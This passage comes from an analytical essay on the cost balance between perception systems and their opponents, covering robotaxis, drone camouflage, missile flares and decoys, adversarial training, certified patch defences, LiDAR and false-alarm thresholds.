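Robotaxis offer an example with clearer dates, though it involved an accident and no opponent. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars' software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo took nine days to find and test a fix, which it began installing on 20 December, and another 23 days to update its passenger fleet, finishing on 12 January 2024.

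That total of 32 days is close to the time Germany took to get around Window by changing tactics. The fleet then had only a few hundred cars, and connecting to them presumably didn't cause the delay. A company has to check that a fix for one odd truck doesn't make the car worse in other situations, and it has good reason to install the fix gradually.

A fast update system also doesn't help if whoever runs it doesn't issue a fix. The sticker method that researchers published in 2018 still fooled one of the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested years later. Nobody seems to have been using such stickers against that car on real roads, so its maker had little reason to hurry. A published trick can keep working against civilian vehicles for a very long time because no one uses it.

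### Faster replies and faster tricks

The opponent can also use software to design a new pattern as soon as the old one fails. If both sides become three times as fast, the opponent may be protected for the same share of the time as before, but there are three times as many rounds to pay for.

Faster rounds of repainting and retraining widen the spending gap between the two sides, which favours whichever side spends less per round. Suppose that repainting a truck costs $200, that 1,000 trucks share one design, and that retraining the drones to recognise the repainted trucks costs $50,000 (all invented figures). Each round costs the truck crews $200,000 in total, four times what the drones' owner pays. The crews spend $5,000 a day more than the owner if there is a new round every 30 days, and $15,000 a day more if there is one every ten days. With only 100 trucks, repainting costs $20,000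 a round, so the owner spends more than the crews and falls further behind as the pace increases.

Faster software should therefore help the drones' owner when a large fleet shares a paint scheme. A computer can design a new pattern in minutes, but people still have to paint the trucks, while the owner can copy a retrained model to every drone at almost no cost. The truck crews' best response may be to stop sharing designs. Britain gave every dazzle-painted ship a different pattern so that German crews couldn't learn to recognise types of ship. If every truck crew improvised its own pattern, learning one design at a time would no longer work, and the drones' owner would need a detector that largely ignored paint.

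Opponents who use radio signals or light don't have this disadvantage, because they can often change the signal in software too. Retraining a model between attacks is far too slow against a device as fast as Duke University's radar spoofer.

An owner can also prepare a response before anyone uses the countermeasure. Britain did this with Oboe, a radio-beam system that guided bombers to their targets. In January 1944 Germany recovered an Oboe set from a crashed aircraft and was jamming the beams within a week, which cut the share of accurate bombing from 90% to less than 25%. But Britain had expected this and immediately switched to new wavelengths. It also kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which O'Dell reports worked for more than six months.

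Truck crews could easily repeat the Germans' mistake. A crew can't see how its paint affects a drone's detector, and if drones become able to recognise the stripes, the crew may not find out until its truck is hit. Even then, the crew won't know whether the software or a person found the truck.

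## When the cost advantage changes sides

Retraining can restore a detector only if the sensor can still measure some difference between a real object and its imitation. Engineers call such a difference a discriminator. The cost advantage depends on whether a discriminator exists and, if it does, whether it is cheaper for the perception system's owner to measure it or for the opponent to remove it.

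Suppose that real objects give an average reading of $\mu_R$ on some measurement and imitations an average of $\mu_I$, and that individual readings scatter around both averages in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The separation between the two groups is

$$d = \frac{|\mu_R-\mu_I|}{\sigma}$$

A detector with its threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies 31% of objects when the averages are one standard deviation apart ($d = 1$), 16% when $d$ is 2 and 2% when $d$ is 4. The owner can raise $d$ with a more precise sensor, and the opponent can lower it with a closer imitation. If the averages are equal, neither a better sensor nor more training data helps, and the owner has to measure something else. A second, independent measurement raises the total separation to $\sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2}$, so the opponent has to match both properties.

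Designers of heat-seeking missiles found ways to tell targets from simple decoys, which made those decoys unreliable. Missile defence designers have had much less success doing this in space, despite spending far more money.

### Heat-seeking missiles

A heat-seeking missile finds and follows an aircraft without human help after launch, which makes it one of the oldest autonomous perception systems in use. Its owner is the side that fires it, and the opponent is the side flying the aircraft.

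Smithsonian magazine's *Infrared Countermeasures* explains how the simpler seekers work. A heat detector sits behind a disc with alternating clear and opaque blades, which chops the incoming radiation into pulses. When the missile points straight at the target, the pulses are even. When it points to one side, the pulses vary in length, and the missile moves its fins until the pulses are even again. The seeker has a very narrow view and forms no picture, so it cannot check whether the hot object is an aircraft.

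A flare is a burning pellet, often based on magnesium, that gives off more heat than the engine. While both are in view, a simple seeker steers roughly for their average position, weighted by brightness. If the aircraft is at $x_a$ with brightness $S$ and the flare is at $x_f$ with brightness $J$, the missile aims at

$$x = \frac{S x_a + J x_f}{S+J}$$

A flare four times as bright as the engine and 50 metres behind it moves the missile's aim point 40 metres back. As the flare and the aircraft draw apart, the aircraft leaves the seeker's narrow field of view and the missile follows the flare.

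A declassified American memorandum, *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL (AA-2)*, found that existing flares worked well against a Soviet copy of the early American Sidewinder air-to-air missile. Earlier studies had found that manoeuvring the aircraft helped only a little. A simple flare costs on the order of $100, so the side using flares had a large cost advantage at this stage.

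#### Colour, movement and shape

Flares are bright because they burn much hotter than a jet's exhaust, but the heat also gives them a different colour in the infrared. A two-colour seeker detects the difference by dividing the radiation it measures at a shorter wavelength by the radiation at a longer one. Planck's law, which relates an object's temperature to the radiation it emits, can be used to calculate this ratio. For wavelengths of 2 and 4 micrometres, it is 0.6 for an ideal surface at about 630°C and 5.2 for one at about 1,930°C. Size and distance cancel out of the ratio, so a bigger flare of the same kind doesn't help the jet.

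Flare makers responded with mixtures whose colour is closer to an engine's. Missile designers could also tell flares from aircraft by their movement, because an ordinary flare slows quickly after release. Flare makers then produced streamlined and rocket-propelled flares. The newest seekers form an image, in which an aircraft has a recognisable outline. The U.S. Air Force's *AIM-9 Sidewinder* lists such a seeker on the current AIM-9X, which cost about $400,000 in 2019. That price also covers the motor, the warhead and better steering, so it overstates the cost of telling aircraft from flares. But a decoy with an aircraft's colour, speed and outline would effectively be a small aircraft and would cost more than $100.

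Aviation Today describes a video that the French procurement agency showed to journalists at NATO trials in 2011. In the video, a Mirage fighter dropped traditional flares but couldn't shake a new tracker. One video chosen by the agency can't establish a success rate, and the same article still called flares by far the cheapest and most reliable all-round protection.

*Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures* (Jackman, 2011) found in simulations that well-timed flares defeated most shoulder-launched missiles, including some that compared colours to tell flares from aircraft. A flare manufacturer paid for the research, and the modelled seekers did not form images. The results still suggest that a cheap countermeasure can remain somewhat useful after a way to recognise it exists, especially while many older missiles are in service.

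#### The AIM-9P and the wrong flares

A seeker's method of rejecting decoys can also work only on the decoys its designers had. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (Palmer, 2012) reproduces a recollection from a former member of an American unit that secretly flew Soviet-made fighters in Nevada. In 1987 the unit tested the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder designed to reject flares. It rejected American flares and flew straight for the target, but it steered toward Soviet ones, which were "dirty, and none of them looked the same". They differed from American flares in burn time, intensity and separation.

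The AIM-9P had no trained neural network, but it failed much like the robot that had learned to recognise only walking Marines. Its designers had tuned it to flares they could easily get, and tests with those flares could only confirm that it worked. The Soviet flares also varied, so a rule covering them all would have been harder to write. This account comes from one person's memory 25 years later and includes no count of hits and misses.

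Something similar may have happened in June 2017, when an American pilot fired a heat-seeking AIM-9X at a Syrian Su-22 from 1.5 miles away and missed after the Syrian pilot released flares. The Dupuy Institute's *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?* (2017) reports speculation that the missile's makers had calibrated it to American flares. The miss could have had other causes, such as a faulty missile. The American pilot then shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile, which flares do not affect.

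#### Laser jammers

A jammer sends pulses of infrared into the seeker, where they mix with the pulses from the spinning disc and make the missile steer the wrong way. The jammer's signal has to be stronger than the aircraft's own infrared signature. According to Smithsonian magazine, directed beams are 2 to 50 times as strong, and lasers 300 to 2,000 times.

But a laser's beam is narrow, so the aircraft also needs sensors to detect a launch and a turret to follow the missile. The crew then relies on a perception system too, and that system can raise false alarms or miss launches. Jamming also requires knowledge of the missile. According to Aviation Today, a lamp-type jammer with the wrong pulses can act as a beacon and make the aircraft easier to hit.

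Barone (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's CIRCM and the evolution of IR countermeasures*, reports that the US Army had fitted nearly 700 sets of the CIRCM laser jammer to its helicopters by early 2026. Those helicopters had flown more than 70,000 hours without a loss to the threats the jammer covers. That record comes from the manufacturer and means little unless we know how many missiles were fired at the helicopters. Barone also describes new missile seekers designed to resist lasers, so the jammer may itself need to be upgraded or replaced.

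Flares stayed cheap, so cost per success can't by itself explain why air forces bought lasers. If a salvo of ten $100 flares works one time in ten, it costs $10,000 per missile defeated, a fortieth of the price of a new Sidewinder. But a crew whose flares fail doesn't get another try. For a helicopter worth $30 million (an invented figure), raising the chance of escape from 50% to 90% saves $12 million on average each time someone fires at it. A $2 million laser jammer with that effect is worth buying if the helicopter has at least a one-in-six chance of being fired at. Better seekers could therefore force the opponent to buy something far more expensive by making flares unreliable, even if flares still worked some of the time.

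#### Protecting airliners

In November 2002, terrorists fired two old shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and both missed. The United States then considered fitting its own airliners with jammers. RAND's *Protecting Commercial Aviation Against the Shoulder-Fired Missile Threat* (2005) put the cost of equipping 6,800 aircraft at about $11 billion, or $1.6 million each. Operating the jammers would cost another $2.1 billion a year, or about $310,000 per aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security* (2006) gave a range of $1 million to $3 million per aircraft.

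Running costs mattered more than the purchase price. In a briefing on the government's programme, Hoy (2007) listed upper limits of $1 million for the thousandth unit and $300 for each takeoff and landing. At that rate, an airliner making five flights a day for 20 years would cost almost $11 million to protect, plus $1 million for the equipment, for a total of about $12 million. Costin (2011) cites a later Homeland Security estimate of $43.3 billion over 20 years for roughly 3,600 large aircraft, which is also about $12 million each.

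Protecting one airliner costs more than a thousand times as much as an old shoulder-launched missile, which can sell for a few thousand dollars on the black market. This comparison slightly overstates the jammer's cost disadvantage, because one jammer can defeat any number of missiles during its 20 years. But whoever fires the missile can pick any aircraft, so the airlines would have to equip all of them. Better missile seekers only partly explain the jammer's price. Aviation Today reported that insurgents were known to have only the two oldest generations of missile, which flares can often still fool. But burning flares are dangerous over a town, and some European countries banned Israeli airliners that carried them.

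If losing an airliner and everyone aboard cost $1 billion (another invented figure), a programme costing $2.2 billion a year would have to prevent about two losses a year to pay for itself. *Acquisition and Use of MANPADS Against Commercial Aviation* (Zeigler, Hou and colleagues) found that nobody had attempted such an attack on a civilian aircraft since 2007. An attack could also ground airlines for days, which would justify spending more, but at that rate of attack the programme probably still wouldn't pay for itself.

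RAND advised the government to postpone a decision and keep developing the technology. Airlines and pilots told GAO (2004), Congress's auditor, that carriers couldn't afford the systems. Magnuson reports in *Shot down* that the 2010 budget request included no more money, after six years and $270 million. Israel faced a greater threat and planned to put laser jammers on its airliners. Most other airlines still fly without jammers because they cost too much for the risk.

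### Decoys above the atmosphere

In missile defence, the owner is the country trying to shoot down a nuclear warhead, and the opponent is the country that launched it. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American Physical Society, divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases. The rocket burns for three to five minutes, then the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The main American system tries to hit the warhead while it coasts.

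Air slows an object of mass $m$ by

$$a = \frac{\rho v^2 C A}{2m}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $A$ the frontal area and $C$ a number that depends on shape. If a warhead weighs 1,000 kilograms and a balloon of the same size and shape weighs one, the balloon slows down 1,000 times as sharply, which is an excellent way to tell them apart in the atmosphere. In space $\rho$ is practically zero, so $a$ is too, and the balloon stays with the warhead for thousands of kilometres. Foil strips like Britain's Window, which lose their speed almost at once in air, also stay with the warhead in space.

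The warhead also travels among debris from its own rocket. A study by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, defines discrimination to include separating warheads from booster stages and fuel tanks as well as from deliberate decoys, according to a summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Radar and infrared sensors can still compare the objects' shape, temperature and motion. But the opponent can also make the warhead look like a decoy, for instance by enclosing it in a balloon like the empty ones around it. Missile engineers call this antisimulation, and it means the empty balloons don't have to resemble a bare warhead. An aircraft can't disguise itself as its decoys in this way, because it would have to look like a falling flare while continuing to fly.

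The formula for separation shows that a defender with a weak discriminator has to shoot at many decoys that resemble the warhead. Suppose one warhead travels with 50 decoys, and the defender accepts at most a 1% chance of not shooting at the warhead. With a separation of 4, the defender has to shoot at about two decoys. With a separation of 3 the number is about 13, and with 2 it is 31. The United States has only a few dozen interceptors of this kind, so modestly better decoys could make it use most of them on a single missile.

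#### Shooting earlier or later

A defender can avoid light decoys by attacking the missile while its rocket is still burning, but this is very expensive. Lamb and colleagues (2026) note in *The Golden Dome Proposal* that the missile has not yet released its warhead at that stage. The target is then one large, bright object. They write that a defender would need many hundreds or even thousands of interceptors in orbit to be sure that one could reach a single missile in time. The opponent could respond by launching several missiles at once.

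The atmosphere strips away light decoys at no cost to the defender, but only in about the last ten seconds of a warhead's flight. A warhead moving at 7 kilometres a second covers 70 kilometres in that time, so the interceptors have to be close to whatever they protect, and the defender needs a separate battery for every city.

Defenses against nuclear weapons also have almost no room for error. Lamb and colleagues estimate that Israel, the United States and their partners intercepted 60–80% of the ballistic missiles that were still on course in Iran's attack of April 2024, which was good enough against conventional warheads. If a defender had an independent 80% chance of intercepting each of ten nuclear warheads, it would have an 11% chance of stopping all ten. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99% chance of intercepting each one.

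The United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957, in 2020 dollars, and the physicists conclude that no system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* summarises their forecast that, within 15 years, defences that attack the coasting warhead can't be expected to deal reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* argues that cheaper warheads and decoys already gave the attacker the advantage in the 1980s, when Nitze's test was American policy.

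#### The missile-defence side's answer

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the first version of the physicists' report, citing recent successful tests and a favourable report from the Pentagon's own testers, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Those tests show that an interceptor can hit a warhead in space. How well they predict its ability to tell a warhead from decoys depends on how closely the test decoys resembled an enemy's, the same difficulty the AIM-9P ran into.

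CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* bases a stronger case on what decoys cost the countries that built them. The United States had spent the equivalent of $9.4 billion on its main programme by 1978. Developing chaff, the missile version of foil strips, took almost a decade, and by 1991 a single flight test could cost $100 million. The Navy's first set of countermeasures for its Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and would have failed, because engineers had cut the chaff to the wrong frequencies and the decoys were too small for the Soviet radar to see. When the Soviet Union tried inflatable decoys against its own experimental defence in 1961, the radar operators could tell them apart from the warhead.

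An attacker also can't easily find out whether a decoy still works. The defender may update its discrimination software without anyone outside noticing, while a replacement decoy can take years to design and test.

This is good evidence that not every country with a missile can add effective decoys for almost no money, but it doesn't reverse the cost advantage. Spending on the American programme peaked at about $7.7 billion a year in 1989, in 2024 dollars. Even ten years at that peak, plus everything spent by 1978, would be less than a quarter of what the United States has spent on missile defence. The comparison is rough, because the spending also covered manoeuvring warheads and the programme was meant to defeat Soviet defences, not American ones.

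According to CSIS, the US Air Force also came to prefer extra warheads to decoys, because the two cost about the same and warheads were more likely to get through. Better discrimination doesn't help the defender against extra warheads, because they are all real targets. A country with few warheads is less able to choose them over decoys. North Korea said in June 2024 that it had tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean video suggested that the test failed.

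CSIS offers the recent interceptions in Ukraine as a reason to think again, but they are weak evidence about decoys in space, because Patriot interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where air drag exposes light decoys. Both sides of the argument may well be right that attackers can't rely on their decoys and defenders can't rely on their sensors. This uncertainty hurts the defender more, because it can lose a city through one mistake.

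### Where cars and drones fit

Cars and drones mostly work in surroundings more like the heat-seeker's. A printed pedestrian is flat, an unheated mannequin is cold, and a dummy launcher doesn't drive away. A machine with the right sensor can use each of these differences to spot the fake, and the opponent has to pay to remove them. Many adversarial patterns leave enough information in the camera image for a person to still recognize a stop sign or a truck, but the detector fails to use it. By contrast, a person could not pick out a warhead hidden among identical balloons.

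A car can also get a better view by slowing down as it approaches, and a drone can circle and look again, though a cheap drone may not have enough battery left. An interceptor in space meets its target at many kilometres a second and gets only one pass.

Military drones, like missile defences, are at a disadvantage because the opponent controls the real target. A truck's crew can paint it, cover it or disguise it as a civilian lorry, just as a missile designer can wrap a warhead. A vandal can alter a sign, but he has no such control over the pedestrians and cars that a robotaxi has to recognise, so he is less able to hide things than a drone's opponent is.

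Mistakes are more serious for a robotaxi company than for a drone unit. The drone unit can accept a fairly high rate of misses and send another drone, much as a pilot can fire a second missile. The robotaxi company can't risk ignoring a pedestrian, so it has to set its detection threshold low, as a missile-defence commander would, and accept some needless stops.

The prankster's traffic cones in Denver come closest to decoys in space because they are real cones, and no sensor could distinguish them from cones placed by a road crew. A rebroadcast satellite signal is nearly as hard to reject, since only its timing and direction differ from the original's. In such cases the system's owner has to rely on other information, such as a city's list of roadworks or a second source of position.

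## What it costs to make perception robust

Most tricks played on cars and drones leave some difference between the real object and the fake, but the owner has to pay for a system that can detect it. That system needs retraining and extra sensors, and its software runs more slowly. A more defensive system also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, which is nearly all the time for a robotaxi.

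### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to attack the model while it is still learning. For each training picture, adversarial training first searches for a small change that makes the loss as large as possible, then trains the model on the changed picture with the original label:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

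Here $f_\theta$ is the model with internal numbers $\theta$, $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its label and $L$ is the loss. The change $\delta$ can alter each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The opponent chooses $\delta$ in the inner search, and the owner chooses $\theta$ in the outer one.

The inner search makes the method expensive because it usually takes about ten steps per picture, and each step runs the model again. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one round of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times for a whole training run. But the owner pays for this only once per model, and a robust model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. In the cost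 formula, adversarial training raises $G$ but not $r$, so the added expense per unit can be small in a large fleet.

#### How far more computing goes

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether spending more would solve the problem. They used CIFAR-10, a standard test with tiny pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. They trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted a curve to the results:

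$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Their best model classified 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly, up from the previous record of about 71%. The curve levelled off near 90%, partly because the attack spoils some pictures so badly that people can't recognise them either. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation their best model needed, for a problem far simpler than driving.

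The forecast assumed the training methods of 2024, so a better method could make it obsolete. According to the study, halving a model's size while keeping its robustness takes only about 10% more computing during training. That should help when the model has to run on a drone's small computer.

The record has moved little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the best scored 75.28% on the same CIFAR-10 test. None of the models was newer than 2024, so the record may have stalled only because researchers stopped submitting new ones. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% in 2024 with a billion-parameter model, against an attacker allowed half as large a change as on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and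 colleagues, November 2026) compared four leading robust models, and the best scored 62.3% under attack and 79.7% without one.

#### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report those models' accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of an ordinary model. Bunzel compared the two kinds of model.

| Test | Best ordinary model | Average of the ten most robust models | Difference |
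|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 74.9% | 21.2 points |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 77.9% | 13.1 points |

A loss of six points means that the robust CIFAR-10 models make almost 13 times as many mistakes on untouched pictures. Some of this gap comes from comparing different designs. All the robust models together lost 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the test, when compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Owners can recover some accuracy by combining a robust model with an ordinary one. One such hybrid came closest to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, trailing it by 4.3 points.

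#### Training against printed patterns

All these scores assume an opponent who can alter every pixel slightly, which nobody can do to a truck on a road. A printed pattern changes fewer pixels but can change them completely, and robustness to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on images that combined strong patches on the objects with a faint disturbance over the whole image. They then tested the detectors on two kinds of clothing designed to hide the wearer, neither of which had appeared in training. One detector scored 60.2% and 56.4% in average precision, a measure that falls with both missed objects and false detections. The first score was 29.7 points higher than that of the best earlier defence. The team reused calculations between steps, which kept the computation needed for training close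 to normal.

Training on larger patches does not always make a detector more robust. When Li and colleagues doubled the size of the training patches, the detector became much less robust, possibly because the patches covered so much of each object that there was little left to learn from. An army that wants to recognise trucks painted all over may have the same problem.

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to find and remove the patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 13 attacks and found that attacks designed with a defence in mind could substantially bypass it. Their collection of 94,000 patched images improved existing defences by about 15 points, so sharing data is one of the cheaper ways to strengthen them.

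Adversarial training can also help attackers fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained 36 models this way and found that patterns computed on them fooled other models more often than patterns computed on ordinary models did. An owner who publishes a robust model, or loses a drone that carries one, may therefore give opponents a better tool for attacking everyone else's models.

### Certified defences against patches

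A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer on a particular picture. An opponent therefore can't defeat the defence on that picture with a cleverer patch design unless the patch exceeds that size.

PatchCleanser, the best-known method, covers parts of the picture with blank squares. It uses enough of these masks that, wherever a patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. It runs the model once for each mask. If all the results agree, it accepts that answer, because at least one result came from a picture with no patch showing.

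If the answers disagree, the software takes each masked picture that produced a minority answer and applies every mask again on top of the first. If the first mask hid the patch, the answer stays the same under every second mask, and the software accepts it. If the patch caused the minority answer, the answer changes when a second mask hides the patch, and the software rejects it. If no minority answer passes, the software uses the majority answer. This works provided that the model classifies the unpatched picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, and checking that condition certifies the picture.

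Road signs are hard to protect because a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the number on a speed-limit sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the method on German signs, with square patches covering 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 60 centimetres across that filled the frame, such a patch would be about 9 centimetres wide. A normally trained model had learned to rely on the centre of the sign, and almost none of its answers could be certified. The team then retrained the model on pictures covered by pairs of masks.

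| Model's training | Ordinary signs, no defence | Ordinary signs, with defence | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The new training raised the certified share from 4.8% to 60.0% without changing the defence itself. But the protected model misreads 6.3% of untouched signs, compared with 0.8% for an ordinary undefended model. With normal training, the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one even on signs with patches. The patches in these trials were digital and designed to fool the undefended model, so the last column may overstate how well the defence works, but the certified share doesn't depend on the attack used.

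Accuracy can fall much less on other pictures. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the accuracy of the leading ordinary models it was compared with, and certified 62.1% of the photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image.

#### The cost in speed

With 36 masks, the model must run at least 36 times on every picture, and up to 666 times when the answers disagree. If one run took two milliseconds (an invented figure), a sign on which all the answers agree would take 72 milliseconds. The slowest case would take 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 22 metres. Adding parallel processors would shorten the delay, but the owner would have to buy them for every vehicle, so certification raises $r$ as well as $G$.

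*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) argues that a defence for an autonomous machine should be judged on its speed and use of resources as well as how it copes with new threats. By that standard, masking looks practical for a sign that a car needs to read once, but much less practical for a drone that has to process its whole view many times a second.

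#### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies only to patches within the assumed size. *CertMask* (2025), a newer method, uses patches covering 1% to 3% of the image in its ImageNet tests, a typical size in this research. A pattern covering a whole truck is far outside that range. Most of the work also concerns models that label a picture rather than detectors that find objects in it. Li and colleagues write that certified methods for detectors are slow and work only against tiny disturbances.

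A certificate also requires an untouched picture and its correct label. The owner has these in the laboratory, but a car on the road doesn't, so it can't tell whether the sign in front of it is one of the 60%. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures that may already carry a patch, which PatchCleanser can't do. Another method with the same aim lost about ten points of ordinary accuracy.

Certificates don't help against decoys either. A certificate proves only that a small patch won't change the answer, so a good dummy launcher could receive a valid certificate as a launcher.

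### Extra sensors

A second kind of sensor can expose a fake that fools the first, and adding one to a car has become very cheap. Early self-driving cars carried a roof-mounted LiDAR from the American company Velodyne that cost around $75,000. In late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said it would sell its ATX, a LiDAR for ordinary passenger cars, for less than $200 in 2025. The ATX covers only one direction, while the Velodyne unit covered all of them, but four ATXs would still cost only about a hundredth as much.

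LiDAR worth $800 adds about half a cent per mile over a vehicle's life of 150,000 miles. In the invented example used earlier, an opponent could fool a camera 30% of the time but a camera and a LiDAR together only 9% of the time. Each success at hiding an object would therefore cost the opponent more than three times as much, and few defenses offer that much protection for the price. Robotaxis may need more capable units than the ATX, and the owner also has to pay for installation, calibration, computing and new training data. The extra sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight, and Zhou and colleagues found that some camera-radar models don't.

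Falling LiDAR prices also help attackers, who can now buy the same sensor that a car uses and practise on it at home. Ten years ago, this would have been very expensive.

Even a $200 sensor would add a third to the price of the guided drone in the earlier example. That drone cost $600 and hit 75% of the time, for a cost of $800 per hit. With the sensor, each hit would cost $1,067, even if the sensor restored the full hit rate against camouflaged trucks. The sensor would therefore save money only if camouflage had cut the hit rate below 56%. Its weight and power use would also shorten the drone's flight, so armies have more reason to put a second sensor on an expensive scout drone than on every attack drone.

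### False alarms

Every owner also has to decide how much evidence the machine needs before it acts. If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$, the machine should act when the probability that the object is real exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. A robotaxi should then brake at a probability of only 0.01%. For a drone that attacks without human approval, suppose that striking a civilian vehicle is 20 times as bad as letting a military truck go. It should strike only above 95%. (All these costs are invented, and a model's confidence score is often a poor guide to the real probability.)

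The low threshold makes a robotaxi easy to stop, and the high one makes an autonomous drone easier to fool with paint.

Attacks on cars are rare, so most alarms from even a very accurate attack detector will be false. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so one needless emergency stop every 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week. If there were also four real attacks a week and the cars stopped for all of them, 99% of the emergency stops would be needless. Some of those needless stops could cause collisions, because a driver behind may not brake in time.

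Cars already brake needlessly when nobody is trying to fool them. In February 2022 the American road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), which studies defences that warn of a possible patch, lists false warnings on untouched images among its secondary measures, though they may well be the most important measure for a company carrying passengers.

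Weapons can make the same mistake with much worse results. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Nobody had deceived the system, but British investigators found that its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. A drone retrained to ignore paint could similarly misclassify civilian lorries as targets.

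### When a defended model pays for itself

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, put the loss of ordinary accuracy and the gain in robustness into one calculation. If a share $\rho$ of all inputs are attacks, a model's overall rate of correct answers is

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{ordinary accuracy}+\rho\times\text{accuracy under attack}$$

The defended model gives more correct answers once $\rho$ exceeds

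$$\rho^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the ordinary accuracy lost to the defence and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the accuracy under attack gained from it. The study applied this to a well-known early CIFAR-10 model, for which adversarial training had lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The models with and without the defence performed equally well when about 17% of inputs were attacks, which implies that the defence raised accuracy under attack by about 39 points. Below 17%, the owner was better off without the defence.

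#### Why 17% is not a general rule

The threshold depends on the model and the attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list scores 93.6% on ordinary pictures and 75.28% under attack. Even compared with the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, its threshold would be about 7% if the ordinary model failed on every attacked picture. For the certified road-sign defence, the trial with digital patches gives a threshold of 38%, because those patches fooled the undefended model less than a quarter of the time. If an opponent could always fool the undefended model, the threshold would fall to about 8%, even counting only the defence's certified accuracy.

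The calculation also treats all errors as equally expensive. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold becomes

$$\rho^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+k\,\Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

With $k=10$, the 17% falls to 2%, and with $k=100$, to 0.2%. A high $k$ seems reasonable for deliberate attacks on cars, because an opponent can choose the stop sign at the most dangerous junction, whereas most ordinary errors affect a single frame and tracking corrects them. For pranks that only make a car stop, $k$ would be close to 1 or lower.

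What counts as an input is also unclear. A car may photograph one altered sign 100 times on its approach and then meet no others for a year. Attacks must account for far less than even 0.2% of the pictures robotaxis take. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that 1% could be a realistic share and conclude that a rational owner might leave the model undefended even though opponents always attack. On a supply road where most crews have painted their trucks, however, well over 17% of military vehicles could carry a countermeasure. Robust training is therefore easier to justify for the drone than for the robotaxi, unless the robotaxi's rare failures are very serious.

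#### Making attacks less attractive

In the same study, the opponent attacks whenever the chance of success exceeds

$$\mu=\frac{O+R_-}{R_++R_-}$$

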